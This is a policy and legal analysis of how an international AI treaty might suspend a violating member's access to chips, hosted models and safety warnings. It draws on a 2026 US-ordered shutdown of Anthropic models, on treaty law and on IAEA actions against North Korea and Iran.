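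Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers doubted the stated reason and saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models. Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was. A treaty body could expect similar suspicions if it ordered a suspension without publishing its evidence.

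### How allies responded

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the shutdown. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies said the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" that non-American users were treated differently (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Making China the elephant in the room*). President Macron welcomed Washington's recognition of the dangers of frontier models but called its reaction "strictly nationalist". He also warned that American AI firms could lose value if they switched off access like a light, and promised more money for French AI (Newsday, 2026).

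The allies mainly wanted the access back. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a plan to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models. Diplomats said the partners might be countries or companies, according to Arab News. The European Commission responded in more legal terms, saying that such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

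The dispute continued before the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, even though Fable 5 was available again by then. European governments had been asking for Mythos to defend against cyberattacks, but at first only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate it. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, describes allies who were frustrated that Washington kept changing course and were building their own defence AI while asking for access. The official agenda barely mentioned the subject.

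Many politicians concluded that Europe needed its own supply. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. On 3 June, before the shutdown, the European Commission had published a plan to triple data centre capacity in the EU within five to seven years. Nolan reports that the plan calls for an estimated €422 billion over a decade, and that the Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. Only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

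So there has been more talk of independence than movement towards it. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes businesses that fear buying local would be inefficient. In November NATO became more reliant on American suppliers. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reports that the alliance's operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help. Six months is too short to judge, since nobody can build a frontier AI industry that fast. But the allies' behaviour so far suggests that a state can resent its dependence on a supplier for years without ending it.

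Ito recommends that governments and firms use several models and be able to switch between them, so that losing any one does little damage, which is cheaper than building a national model. This protects against a company that drops a customer, but less well against a government that controls several of the companies. According to DW, OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so a country that used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would have had two suppliers exposed to the same government. To protect itself from Washington, it would need a supplier outside the United States. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls cannot cut off that supply.

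### Leverage and reliance

The easier a benefit is to revoke, the more reason a recipient has not to rely on it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab made a similar point to Nolan about the June order, saying it might give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on the country later. A treaty that offered hosted models would face this problem from the start. A cautious member would accept the offer, keep an open-weight model running at home, and train its staff on both. If the member were later suspended, it would lose some quality and convenience, which may not be much of a penalty.

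Drafters could avoid the problem by giving members things that nobody can take back, but then they would have nothing to withdraw as a penalty. The options in the middle of the table may have some merit. A hospital could plan around chips with six-month licences, but not around an account that might close this evening, and a member that kept cheating would still face a serious loss. Several other arrangements could make members more willing to rely on a revocable benefit, though each has a drawback.

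One option is joint control, in which several states each hold part of the key that signs chip licences, so that no single government could stop another's chips. Much would depend on what happens when they disagree. If licences lapse unless enough key holders sign, a few states can cut off a member by refusing. If they renew unless enough key holders object, a few allies can protect a violator by not objecting. The second rule seems better for a benefit that hospitals or power grids depend on, and the first for chips in a laboratory that the members already distrust.

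The hardware would need joint control as well. Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism could let one bloc restrict another's chips in unexpected ways. They suggest that two rival blocs might each supply a security processor for the same device, with the device locking if their results differed. Neither side could then use a secret weakness in its own processor to evade the rules. But either side might be able to stop the chips by making the processors disagree, so the design protects better against cheating than against sabotage.

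Joint control of hosted models is harder because the company runs the machines and its government can give it orders. Moving the machines abroad does not solve this. The French AI and Digital Council thinks hosting data and compute in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not stop the United States from switching off American services.

The treaty might require 60 days' notice before a suspension takes effect, which would give hospitals and businesses time to find another supplier and give the accused government a last chance to comply. But a violator could use the same 60 days to collect model outputs for distillation or finish a training run. A sensible compromise would be to cut off the suspected laboratory at once and give everyone else notice, if the supplier can tell them apart.

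Escrow means leaving something valuable with a neutral third party, which hands it over if a stated event occurs. A developer could deposit a model's weights with an operator in a neutral country. If the developer or its government stopped serving a member without a decision by the treaty body, the operator would run the model for that member. This would protect states that follow the rules and keep the penalty for those that do not. But the deposit would need constant updating, and it would give thieves another place to steal the weights from. The supplying government would also have to let the weights leave its jurisdiction, and judging by the events of June, the United States would be very reluctant to do that. Supplier governments might be more willing to deposit money to compensate members they had cut off improperly. This would make a wrongful cut-off expensive, though it would not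 keep a hospital's software running.

### Safety research and incident warnings

Withholding warnings takes effect quickly as a penalty, since the sender can stop at once and an old warning soon loses its value. But the danger left unreported can spread back to the states that withheld the warning, because hospitals, banks and power companies in different countries use much of the same software.

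The June shutdown was a mild example of this among allies. The EU had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency when the order arrived. The German Marshall Fund reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter within a week asking Washington to lift the restrictions, and that leading figures thought the decision had weakened collective cyber defence. Nobody has measured how many flaws went unrepaired as a result. The shutdown was short, and the American and European cyber communities still trusted each other afterwards.

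A model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so members may have good reason to deny it to a state they distrust. The provider could still run the model on widely used software and send the suspended state the fixes, withholding the details of each flaw until most users had installed the fix. The state would lose general use of the model without becoming a danger to its neighbours.

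Warnings also need to go both ways. A government that no longer receives incident reports has little reason to send any, and its laboratories are the ones the other members most need to hear about. Withholding safety research has a similar drawback, and much of that research is public anyway. Methods that make a model both safer and more capable are a harder case, because a violator might use them to catch up with its rivals. Members could reasonably withhold some of these. For everything else, the treaty could state that a suspended member still receives warnings and repairs and must still report its own incidents.

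## The legal power to suspend a member

A government may refuse to share something it never promised. But if a treaty promises its members chips or hosted access, the suppliers must provide them, and cutting off a violator breaks that duty unless the law allows it. The legal basis can be a clause in the treaty, the general law on broken treaties, or the law of countermeasures, under which a state may respond to another's unlawful act with a proportionate act that would otherwise be unlawful. Some lawyers would add an organisation's unwritten powers over its members, but this basis is more doubtful.

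### Clauses that members have already accepted

An express clause is the safest basis, because the violator agreed to it on joining.

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides, and by what majority | What the state loses | Way back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA Statute, Articles XII.A.7 and XII.C | Failure to correct a violation within a reasonable time | Board of Governors, by simple majority | Assistance, and possibly materials and equipment already supplied | None stated |
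| IAEA Statute, Article XIX.B | Persistent violation of the statute or of an agreement under it | General Conference, by two-thirds, on the Board's recommendation | Privileges and rights of membership | None stated |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII | Failure to do what the Executive Council asked by its deadline | Conference of all members, by two-thirds if it cannot reach consensus, on the Council's recommendation | Rights and privileges under the convention | Penalty lasts until the state takes the necessary action |
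| UN Charter, Article 5 | Preventive or enforcement action by the Security Council against the state | General Assembly, by two-thirds, on a Security Council recommendation that any permanent member can veto | Rights and privileges of membership | The Security Council may restore them |
| UN Charter, Article 6 | Persistent violation of the Charter's principles | As for Article 5 | Membership | None stated |
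| UN Charter, Article 19 | Arrears equal to two years' contributions | Nobody, since the loss is automatic | Vote in the General Assembly | Payment, or the Assembly's permission if the state could not help the arrears |

The IAEA statute has separate rules for suspending assistance and suspending membership rights. The Board can suspend assistance by a simple majority, but only after several steps. Inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to remedy the violation and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not remedy it, the Board may stop the agency's own assistance and direct other members to stop theirs. An AI treaty body would badly need the power to stop assistance from others, since companies and governments would supply most of the benefits.

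These powers concern projects and other arrangements under the agency's safeguards. The wording does not make clear whether a state that breaks the terms of one project can also lose help with an unrelated one, such as a cancer clinic.

Suspending a member's rights in the IAEA is harder. It requires a "persistent" violation, a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds vote of the General Conference. A single violation, however grave, may not count as persistent. The persistence requirement would be a bad rule to copy in an AI treaty, where one secret training run might do all the damage.

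Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a better trigger for penalties. The Executive Council asks a member to take certain steps by a deadline. If the member fails to do so, the Council can recommend a penalty and the Conference can impose it. Members may still disagree about what originally happened, but it is usually fairly easy to tell whether a state met a deadline. The members used this clause against Syria in 2021. In more serious cases, the Conference can also recommend that members take collective measures that conform to international law, and it can refer the matter to the United Nations.

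The United Nations' *Chapter II*, the part of the Charter on membership, makes suspension harder still. The Security Council must first act against the state and then recommend its suspension, and any of the five permanent members can veto either step. Neither they nor their close allies therefore need fear suspension under Article 5. The UN has never suspended a member under Article 5 or expelled one under Article 6. Even discussion of these articles is rare. The United Nations' *Articles 5 and 6*, an entry in its record of Charter practice, reports that no questions about applying or interpreting them arose in the period it covers.

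Article 19 needs no vote, but politics can still block it, because someone must be willing to apply the penalty to a great power. By 1964 the Soviet Union's arrears had passed the limit because it refused to pay for peacekeeping operations that it considered illegal. The General Assembly avoided formal votes for almost the whole session so that it would not have to decide whether the Soviet Union could vote. In August 1965 the United States gave up trying to enforce the rule.

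### The general law on broken treaties

If a treaty has no suspension clause, its members can rely on the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work. China is a party. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American governments have accepted that much of it states customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

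Article 60 lets states suspend or end a treaty after a material breach. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run above an agreed limit would surely qualify. A late report on chip numbers might qualify if members could not verify anything without such reports.

Suppose an AI treaty has 60 members and one of them commits a material breach. Article 60 gives the rest several options:

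- The other 59 may suspend the treaty, in whole or in part, between themselves and the violator. They must be unanimous, so the violator needs only one loyal ally to stop them.
- A member that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator without asking anyone. A state whose power grid the forbidden model had attacked could probably do this. If the model has not yet harmed anyone, it is hard to say which member is specially affected.
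- Any member may suspend the treaty with respect to itself, if the treaty is such that one party's breach radically changes the position of them all. Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example, and limits on AI training would probably count too. But a member that used this option would be releasing itself from the limits. It might start a forbidden training run of its own, which protects that member but is a terrible way to punish the first one.

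The procedure is slow. Under Article 65, a state must notify the others of what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they have not reached one within 12 months, any of them can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. Under Article 45, a state can lose its right to suspend if it knows about a breach and behaves as though the treaty were still working normally. A government that keeps delivering chips for a year after learning of a secret data centre may have lost that right.

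Article 60 does not override a treaty's own rules on breaches, so drafters can write a quicker procedure with a lower voting threshold. It also does not apply to provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. If one state mistreats prisoners of war, for example, its enemy may not suspend protections for prisoners in response. An AI safety treaty is probably not humanitarian in this sense, so Article 60 would not by itself protect a suspended state's hospitals.

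The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, relied on these principles in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory since 1920 under a mandate from the League of Nations. In 1966 the UN General Assembly declared the mandate terminated because South Africa had violated its duties. South Africa argued that the League's rules had given nobody the power to revoke a mandate. The court held that the right to end a treaty for breach exists even if the treaty does not mention it, again with an exception for humanitarian protections. It also rejected the argument that the League's unanimity rule would have required South Africa's consent to revocation, because nobody can expect a wrongdoer to agree to that.

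The judges added that other states' refusal to recognise South Africa's rule should not deprive the people of Namibia of the advantages of international cooperation. This is a useful precedent for drafting exemptions, but the opinion is less encouraging as a precedent for enforcement, since South Africa remained in Namibia until 1990.

### Countermeasures

A state taking countermeasures temporarily stops performing one of its duties, which the other side's earlier violation excuses, but it does not suspend the treaty. The duty can come from a different treaty than the one violated. A government could in principle withhold AI benefits because another state had broken a fisheries agreement, which is one reason for drafters of an AI treaty to address countermeasures.

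The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. The injured state must first call on the violator to comply, give notice of the measures and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Its response must be proportionate to the injury. It may use the measures only to make the violator comply, so it must end them once the violator does, and it should choose reversible measures as far as possible. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.

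Closing a ministry's account with an AI provider fits these conditions well because the provider can reopen it. Erasing the models a member had stored on pooled compute would fit them badly. Cutting off a whole country over one late report would probably be disproportionate, even if the supplier could easily restore the service.

It is less clear which states may act. If a member trains a forbidden model and keeps it in a laboratory, every other member has reason to worry, but none has suffered a particular injury. The commission left open whether states in that position may take countermeasures in the common interest, and governments still disagree.

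The rules are stricter for organisations. Under the commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations, an organisation may take countermeasures against a member for breaking the organisation's rules only if those rules provide for countermeasures. An AI treaty body therefore could not use countermeasures to make up for a missing clause. If a member has broken some other duty owed to the organisation, countermeasures must be consistent with the organisation's rules, and there must be no other appropriate way to induce compliance.

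### How Greece lost its case

In *Application of Interim Accord* (2011), the International Court of Justice considered a state that had withheld a promised benefit and then offered several of these justifications at once. Greece objected to its northern neighbour calling itself Macedonia. In a 1995 agreement, Greece promised not to oppose the country's entry into international organisations as long as it was referred to there as "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". At NATO's 2008 summit in Bucharest, Greece opposed the country's admission anyway. The country, now called North Macedonia, brought the case against Greece that November.

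Greece's main argument was that it had kept its promise. In case the judges disagreed, it offered three excuses, all based on violations by the other side. One was an old contract principle that a party need not perform its duties if the other party has not performed the matching ones. Greece argued that this principle required no notice and was less rigid than the alternatives. The other two excuses were Article 60 and countermeasures, though Greece had earlier told the court that it was not relying on either.

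The judges examined each alleged violation, including school textbooks that depicted a "greater Macedonia", billboards showing an altered Greek flag, the renaming of an airport, and bad faith in the talks about the name. Greece proved only one violation. In 2004 an army regiment had used a symbol that the agreement banned. Greece complained, and the use stopped that year.

The regiment's use of the symbol was not enough to support any of Greece's three excuses. The judges did not regard it as a material breach, and they found no evidence that Greece's objection in 2008 was a response to it. The use had ended four years earlier, so Greece could hardly have been trying to stop it. By fifteen votes to one, the judges held that Greece had broken the agreement. They did not decide whether the old contract principle is part of international law.

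A government that wants to suspend a violator's benefits should therefore be able to prove the violation, act while it still matters, and say at the time what it is responding to. The judgment also gave little remedy to North Macedonia, the state that had lost the benefit. The court declared that Greece had acted unlawfully but ordered nothing further, and North Macedonia joined NATO only in 2020, after changing its name.

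### Implied powers

An organisation might also argue that its duties imply a power to suspend. In a 1949 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations could claim compensation for harm to its staff, although the Charter did not mention such claims. The court reasoned that the organisation must have the powers essential to its duties, even if the Charter does not list them. By the same reasoning, the operator of pooled compute could argue that it cannot keep dangerous training runs off its machines unless it can refuse jobs.

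The standard objection to an implied power to suspend members is that an organisation has only the powers states agree to give it, and states are very unlikely to agree to a penalty by implication. Judge Green Hackworth argued in a 1949 dissent that implied powers must derive from express ones and be necessary for exercising them. On that view, the operator could refuse a dangerous job but could not take away a member's vote or stop its subsidies. If the treaty lists some penalties, it is also harder to argue that members implicitly accepted others.

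UN practice gives the critics some support. In September 1974 the General Assembly rejected the credentials of the South African delegates. A month later France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed South Africa's expulsion. In November the Assembly's president ruled that the delegates could take no further part in the session because their credentials had been rejected. The UN's legal counsel had warned in 1970 that using credentials this way would suspend a member by a route the Charter did not provide. South Africa did not take its seat again until 1994. When the express clause is too hard to use, a determined majority may improvise, leaving every other member unsure what else it might do.

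### Keeping the violator under inspection

Suspending a member's rights leaves its duties in force, whereas suspending the treaty does not. Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, suspending a treaty releases both sides from performing it towards each other until the suspension ends. If the members of an AI treaty suspended all of it against a violator, the violator would no longer owe them inspections, reports or limits on its training runs. They could avoid this by suspending only the provisions on benefits, because Article 60 allows suspension in part.

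Expulsion has the same drawback and is harder to reverse, because the state would have to apply to join again. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the problem by ruling out expulsion.

A suspended member may also choose to leave. A state can withdraw from the IAEA by written notice, but under the statute its duties under project agreements remain in force, so a reactor supplied through the agency is still subject to the agreed checks. Scher and colleagues go much further in their 2025 draft. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large groups of AI chips and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently inoperable, under the supervision of the other members. They concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to maintain in practice, and a government angry enough to leave may well ignore the conditions for leaving.

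### A draft clause for an AI agreement

A suspension clause for an AI treaty with about 60 members might read as follows.

> 1. If the Director of inspections finds that a member has trained a model above the agreed limit, hidden AI chips or refused an inspection, the Director shall send the member the evidence, publish a summary, and list the steps that would correct the violation within 30 days.
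> 2. If the member does not take those steps, the other members may suspend all or part of its pooled compute, subsidised hosted access, new chip licences and voting rights. This requires two-thirds of the members present and voting. The accused member may speak but not vote.
> 3. A suspension takes effect 60 days after the vote, or immediately for the laboratory or data centre involved. Before the vote, the Director may cut off that laboratory or data centre for up to 60 days.
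> 4. The suspended member shall continue to receive incident warnings and security repairs. Its hospitals and its emergency, water and power services shall keep their access.
> 5. The suspended member keeps all its duties. If it withdraws from the treaty, inspections shall continue for three years.
> 6. The member may ask three independent arbitrators to review the decision. They shall rule within 60 days. The suspension continues in the meantime unless they order otherwise.
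> 7. The suspension ends when the Director certifies that the member has taken the required steps. It also ends after 12 months unless the members renew it by the same majority.
> 8. Members may withhold benefits promised in this treaty only under this article.

As in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the trigger for suspension is a member's failure to correct a violation. This gives the member a reason to cooperate, since it loses little if it acts within 30 days. Violations are harder to correct with AI, because a developer cannot untrain a model. The member could delete the weights, but inspectors could not rule out a hidden copy. So the Director would have to ask for things that inspectors can check, such as access to the laboratory's records and staff.

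Paragraph 2 lists only benefits that the members can stop supplying. It leaves out chips already sold because the members could not easily recover them. The clause names each benefit so that a state deciding whether to join, or later whether to cheat, can work out what it could lose.

If all 60 members attend and the accused does not vote, a two-thirds majority requires 40 of the 59 remaining votes, so 20 states could block a suspension. Abstentions do not count as votes, so if 20 states abstained, 26 of the remaining 39 votes would be enough. A single state could block a suspension under the unanimity rule in Article 60. A simple majority of 30 would make suspension easier than a two-thirds majority would, but lagging states might fear that a bloc of rich countries could use it against them.

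Barring the accused member from voting follows the reasoning in the Namibia opinion. It hardly matters among 60 members but becomes very important in a small council.

The 60 days' notice spares businesses a sudden cut and, if the member appeals promptly, gives the arbitrators time to rule before the wider penalty begins. The review needs to be fast because most of the AI models in dispute would be obsolete within three years. Disputes about the IAEA's statute can go to the International Court of Justice, but North Macedonia waited that long for the court's judgment.

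Paragraph 4 protects the suspended state's people and the other members. A government could abuse the exemption by running research through a hospital's account. Providers could limit this by capping each exempt user at roughly its normal level of use.

The hardest choice is how to restore benefits. Under paragraph 7, a member that complies gets its benefits back without a vote, so its rivals cannot keep changing what it must do. The 12-month limit prevents a suspension from continuing through inaction, but it also lets 20 friendly states restore a violator that has done nothing to comply. Drafters who worry more about cheating than about political abuse should remove the limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention in effect has no such limit, because it lets a suspension last until the state acts to comply.

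Under paragraph 8, the members give up their other legal options. Article 60 allows this because the treaty's own rules take precedence over it. A lagging state could then rely on its access without worrying that one supplier would cut it off over an unrelated quarrel. But if the members cannot assemble a two-thirds majority, no state may withhold anything it has promised under the treaty, even from an obvious violator.

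### Two leading states with a veto

The United States and China would probably insist on a veto. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives them one as the only initial members of its Executive Council, and either could use it to protect a friendly country. If the council finds a violation, it may require extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". The list is open-ended but does not mention suspending membership rights.

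Barring the accused from voting does not work in a council of two, the United States and China. The other member would decide alone, and neither government would accept its main rival as its only judge.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) got around a similar problem by having rulings in trade disputes take effect unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject them. In an AI treaty, an independent panel's finding could suspend a benefit automatically unless Washington and Beijing both agreed to stop it. This would prevent the accused country from blocking the penalty alone and its rival from starting one without the panel. The system would then depend heavily on who appointed the panel. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body since 2017, and since December 2019 that body has had too few members to hear cases.

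A leading state with a veto could still face some penalties. The same draft lets any party take Protective Actions on its own as a last resort, including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities, and the council reviews them only afterwards. China could therefore veto the loss of its own pooled compute but not an American cyberattack on its data centres. If drafters keep the veto, they should at least make paragraph 8 lapse whenever a leading state uses its veto in its own case. The other members could then rely on the general law to stop supplying that state, which is much less dangerous than sabotage.

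## Cutting technical assistance: the nuclear agency and North Korea, Iran and Israel

The IAEA has several times used its power to withdraw technical cooperation, the programme of projects, training and equipment that it runs for its members. It cut off Israel in 1981 and North Korea in 1994, and it withdrew part of its help from Iran in 2007.

A technical cooperation project might teach vets to test for foot-and-mouth disease, or help hospitals find newborns with a thyroid disorder. The agency sends experts, buys equipment and pays for scientists to train abroad. Other projects deal with reactor safety, radioactive waste or plans for nuclear power. According to the IAEA, the programme for 2022 and 2023 included 568 proposed new projects, mainly in food, health and safety.

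The sums are modest. In 2024 the agency asked its members for €96 million for the programme's main fund, compared with total agency expenses of €747.8 million. The IAEA's accounts for that year show that 111 of its 177 members paid their full share, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. Divided equally among all members, €96 million is about €540,000 each, though a typical recipient gets more because rich members receive little. Few governments would notice the loss in their budgets. It might matter much more to a hospital, since a poor country may have no other way of training a medical physicist.

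### North Korea in 1994

In 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first account of its nuclear material, and the inspectors' findings did not match it. North Korea admitted extracting a little plutonium from used reactor fuel. The inspectors could not tell whether it had extracted grams or kilograms, and a few kilograms are enough for a bomb. In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, demanded access to more sites and information. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. It suspended the withdrawal in June, then argued that having half-finished it gave North Korea a unique status. It would let inspectors keep their cameras and seals working but would not accept full inspections.

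The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), a chronology for the agency's members, describes how this arrangement broke down. Inspectors did no work in the country between September 1993 and March 1994. In February 1994 the two sides agreed on a list of checks at seven sites. When the inspectors arrived, North Korea blocked some of the checks at the Radiochemical Laboratory, the plant that extracted plutonium.

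The crisis was over a small reactor at Yongbyon, whose fuel rods held the best remaining evidence of what North Korea had done. If inspectors could select and secure certain rods, later measurements would show whether this was the reactor's first load of fuel, as the government maintained, or whether an earlier load had been used to make plutonium. On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the agency that it had already begun removing the rods. It rejected three methods that the agency proposed for preserving the evidence. By early June it was too late to preserve it, and Blix reported that the situation was irreversible.

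On 10 June the Board of Governors suspended all non-medical assistance to North Korea. North Korea could still have responded by opening the other sites, but by then it could not restore the evidence in the fuel rods, whose loss had escalated the dispute.

North Korea retaliated within hours. *UN nuclear agency takes first crack at N Korea* (Whitaker, 1994) reported that North Korea would ask the only two inspectors in the country to leave. On 13 June it withdrew from the IAEA. In the diplomatic note, which the agency published in *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1994), the foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, complained of an unjust resolution imposing "sanctions" and said that normal relations with the agency had become impossible.

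Withdrawing from the IAEA did not release North Korea from inspection. It had to accept safeguards under a separate agreement, required by the 1968 treaty, which the agency held was still in force. After Jimmy Carter, the former US president, met Kim Il Sung in mid-June, North Korea let inspectors stay at Yongbyon. They replaced seals and kept video cameras running at the reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory, so they could be reasonably confident that nobody had taken the used fuel. But in July North Korea kept them out of the fuel factory and the store for fresh fuel. On 22 July its officials read the inspectors a note in which they gave the withdrawal as one reason for refusing the rest of the checks agreed in February.

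Access improved again in September. North Korean officials said they were ready to allow more inspection because talks with the United States were going well, and inspectors soon got into the fuel factory and the store. A visit to a new production line at the Radiochemical Laboratory would have to wait for the outcome of further meetings with the Americans. The agency had said it could not accept any link between its inspections and another country's negotiations, but North Korea made one anyway, as it had in the spring when it let inspectors complete some of the blocked checks as "a special exception".

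So the aid cut had little to do with the improvement. In June 1994 North Korea had two much larger things to consider, the American campaign for UN sanctions and the prospect of a deal. Whitaker described a possible later stage of sanctions that would stop Koreans living in Japan from sending money home. That money was worth between $400 million and $1 billion a year, and North Korea's total annual imports were $1.5 billion. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze the reactor and the plutonium plant. In return the United States promised to arrange the supply of two modern power reactors, at an eventual estimated cost of over $4 billion, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running.

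The threat and the offer came together, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to each. The agency's chronology gives no figure for the suspended aid, but a handful of projects can hardly have mattered compared with either. North Korea responded directly to the aid cut by cooperating less, though even this may have been partly a bargaining move aimed at Washington.

The cut also gave North Korea less reason to stay in the agency. Members lose their assistance if they leave, but once the Board had stopped everything except medical help, North Korea had little left to lose by resigning. A treaty body that withdraws most of a member's benefits at once should expect the same problem.

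The IAEA's General Conference endorsed the Board's decision that September, regretted the withdrawal and hoped that North Korea would rejoin. North Korea has not rejoined. The Agreed Framework collapsed in 2002 and 2003, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and expelled the last inspectors in 2009.

### Iran and its 55 projects

The cut in Iran's assistance began with the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions on 23 December 2006 because Iran had continued to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or the core of a bomb. Resolution 1737 limited the IAEA's technical cooperation with Iran to food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. It made an exception for work on light-water reactors, which protected the power station Russia was building at Bushehr under a billion-dollar contract.

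The agency's staff then had to decide which projects qualified. They examined 55 projects, of which 15 were Iran's own and 40 also involved other countries. They reported the results in *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 2007).

| Decision | Iran's own projects | Shared projects | Total | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 11 | 22 | 33 | Drugs for cancer treatment; groundwater around Tehran; start-up of the Bushehr reactor |
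| Decide case by case | 1 | 11 | 12 | General scientific training; repair of nuclear instruments |
| Stop | 3 | 7 | 10 | Planning for future power stations; radiation treatment of cables |

The staff let a project continue if everything in it served a permitted purpose. For projects with mixed purposes, Iran had to submit a request for each piece of help, and the staff would approve only requests that fitted the resolution. For example, two shared projects on reactor safety remained open to Iran except for anything about heavy-water reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium. Other countries in the shared projects carried on as before.

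Safety was the largest category among the 33 projects that continued, although news reports at the time emphasised medicine and farming. The staff classed 19 as safety projects, six as medical, one as both, and seven as food, farming or humanitarian work. They defined safety broadly, to include protecting radioactive material from theft. The ten projects they stopped were not especially alarming, and five of them concerned management and strategy, such as teaching governments to design better project proposals.

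While the Board considered the matter, the staff put on hold the ten projects, three fellowships, one place on a training course, and 15 items and shipments of equipment. This hold was a very small penalty for what the Security Council had treated as a threat to international peace.

The plan was still contentious. Jahn (2007), in *UN Nuclear Agency Suspends Iran Aid*, cites a diplomat in Vienna who said that the United States and some allies wanted to cancel, restrict or closely monitor half of Iran's projects. Developing countries feared a precedent that could lead to them losing their own assistance over a political quarrel. But they accepted the plan because the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had recommended it, according to DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007). The Board adopted it by consensus on 8 March.

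The procedure probably helped. The Security Council had already made the decision binding, so no member of the Board had to defend the principle. The agency's staff, rather than Iran's opponents, had reviewed the list and given a reason for each project. Governments that shared projects with Iran could see that their part was safe. A body suspending a member's AI benefits could copy this quite easily by having technical staff publish a line-by-line list before the vote.

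The cuts did not slow enrichment. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said after the vote that none of the projects had anything to do with enrichment, which would continue. It did continue, and his claim about the projects is plausible given the list. Technicians had recently assembled hundreds of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in an underground plant near Natanz, and Iran's stated goal was 54,000. The agency had never supplied the enrichment programme, so the cuts took nothing from it. They could only make the government less willing to continue, and there is no sign that they did.

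In the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment, but in return for much more than technical assistance. It got relief from sanctions that were damaging its whole economy. Security Council Resolution 2231, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, ended the earlier resolutions once the IAEA had verified that Iran had taken the agreed steps. This happened in January 2016, and the restrictions on technical cooperation ended at the same time. It would be hard to tell whether those restrictions contributed separately to Iran's concessions.

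The deal broke down after the United States left it in 2018. Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, and by late 2024 it could have enriched enough uranium for one weapon in two weeks or less, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*.

### Iran since the return of UN sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a law passed in July. In September Britain, France and Germany completed a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal that restored earlier UN sanctions. The Board noted in November that Resolution 1737 and five others had applied again since 28 September (IAEA 2025).

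Formally, this restored the limits on technical cooperation. But Iran, China and Russia do not accept that the return was legal. Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, reports that China and Russia have effectively blocked the committee that oversees the sanctions. Under Resolution 1737, that committee is supposed to ask the IAEA how it is applying the limits on assistance.

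Assistance has hardly featured in the dispute since then. In June 2026 the Board passed a resolution reminding Iran of its duty to suspend enrichment, by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions. The text, which the agency published as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), does not mention withholding assistance. By then the Board had put off reporting Iran to the Security Council for a year, each time to give it another chance to cooperate. It reported Iran on 9 September, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors said the resolution had only that one narrow purpose. In *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Murphy (2026) thought the council was unlikely to take concrete action, because Russia and China can veto it.

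Iran also kept its rights as a member. Less than a week after the report to the Security Council, the agency's members elected it to the General Committee, which helps run their annual conference. The United States had tried to prevent this. *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, presents the result as a defeat for Washington, which seems a fair description.

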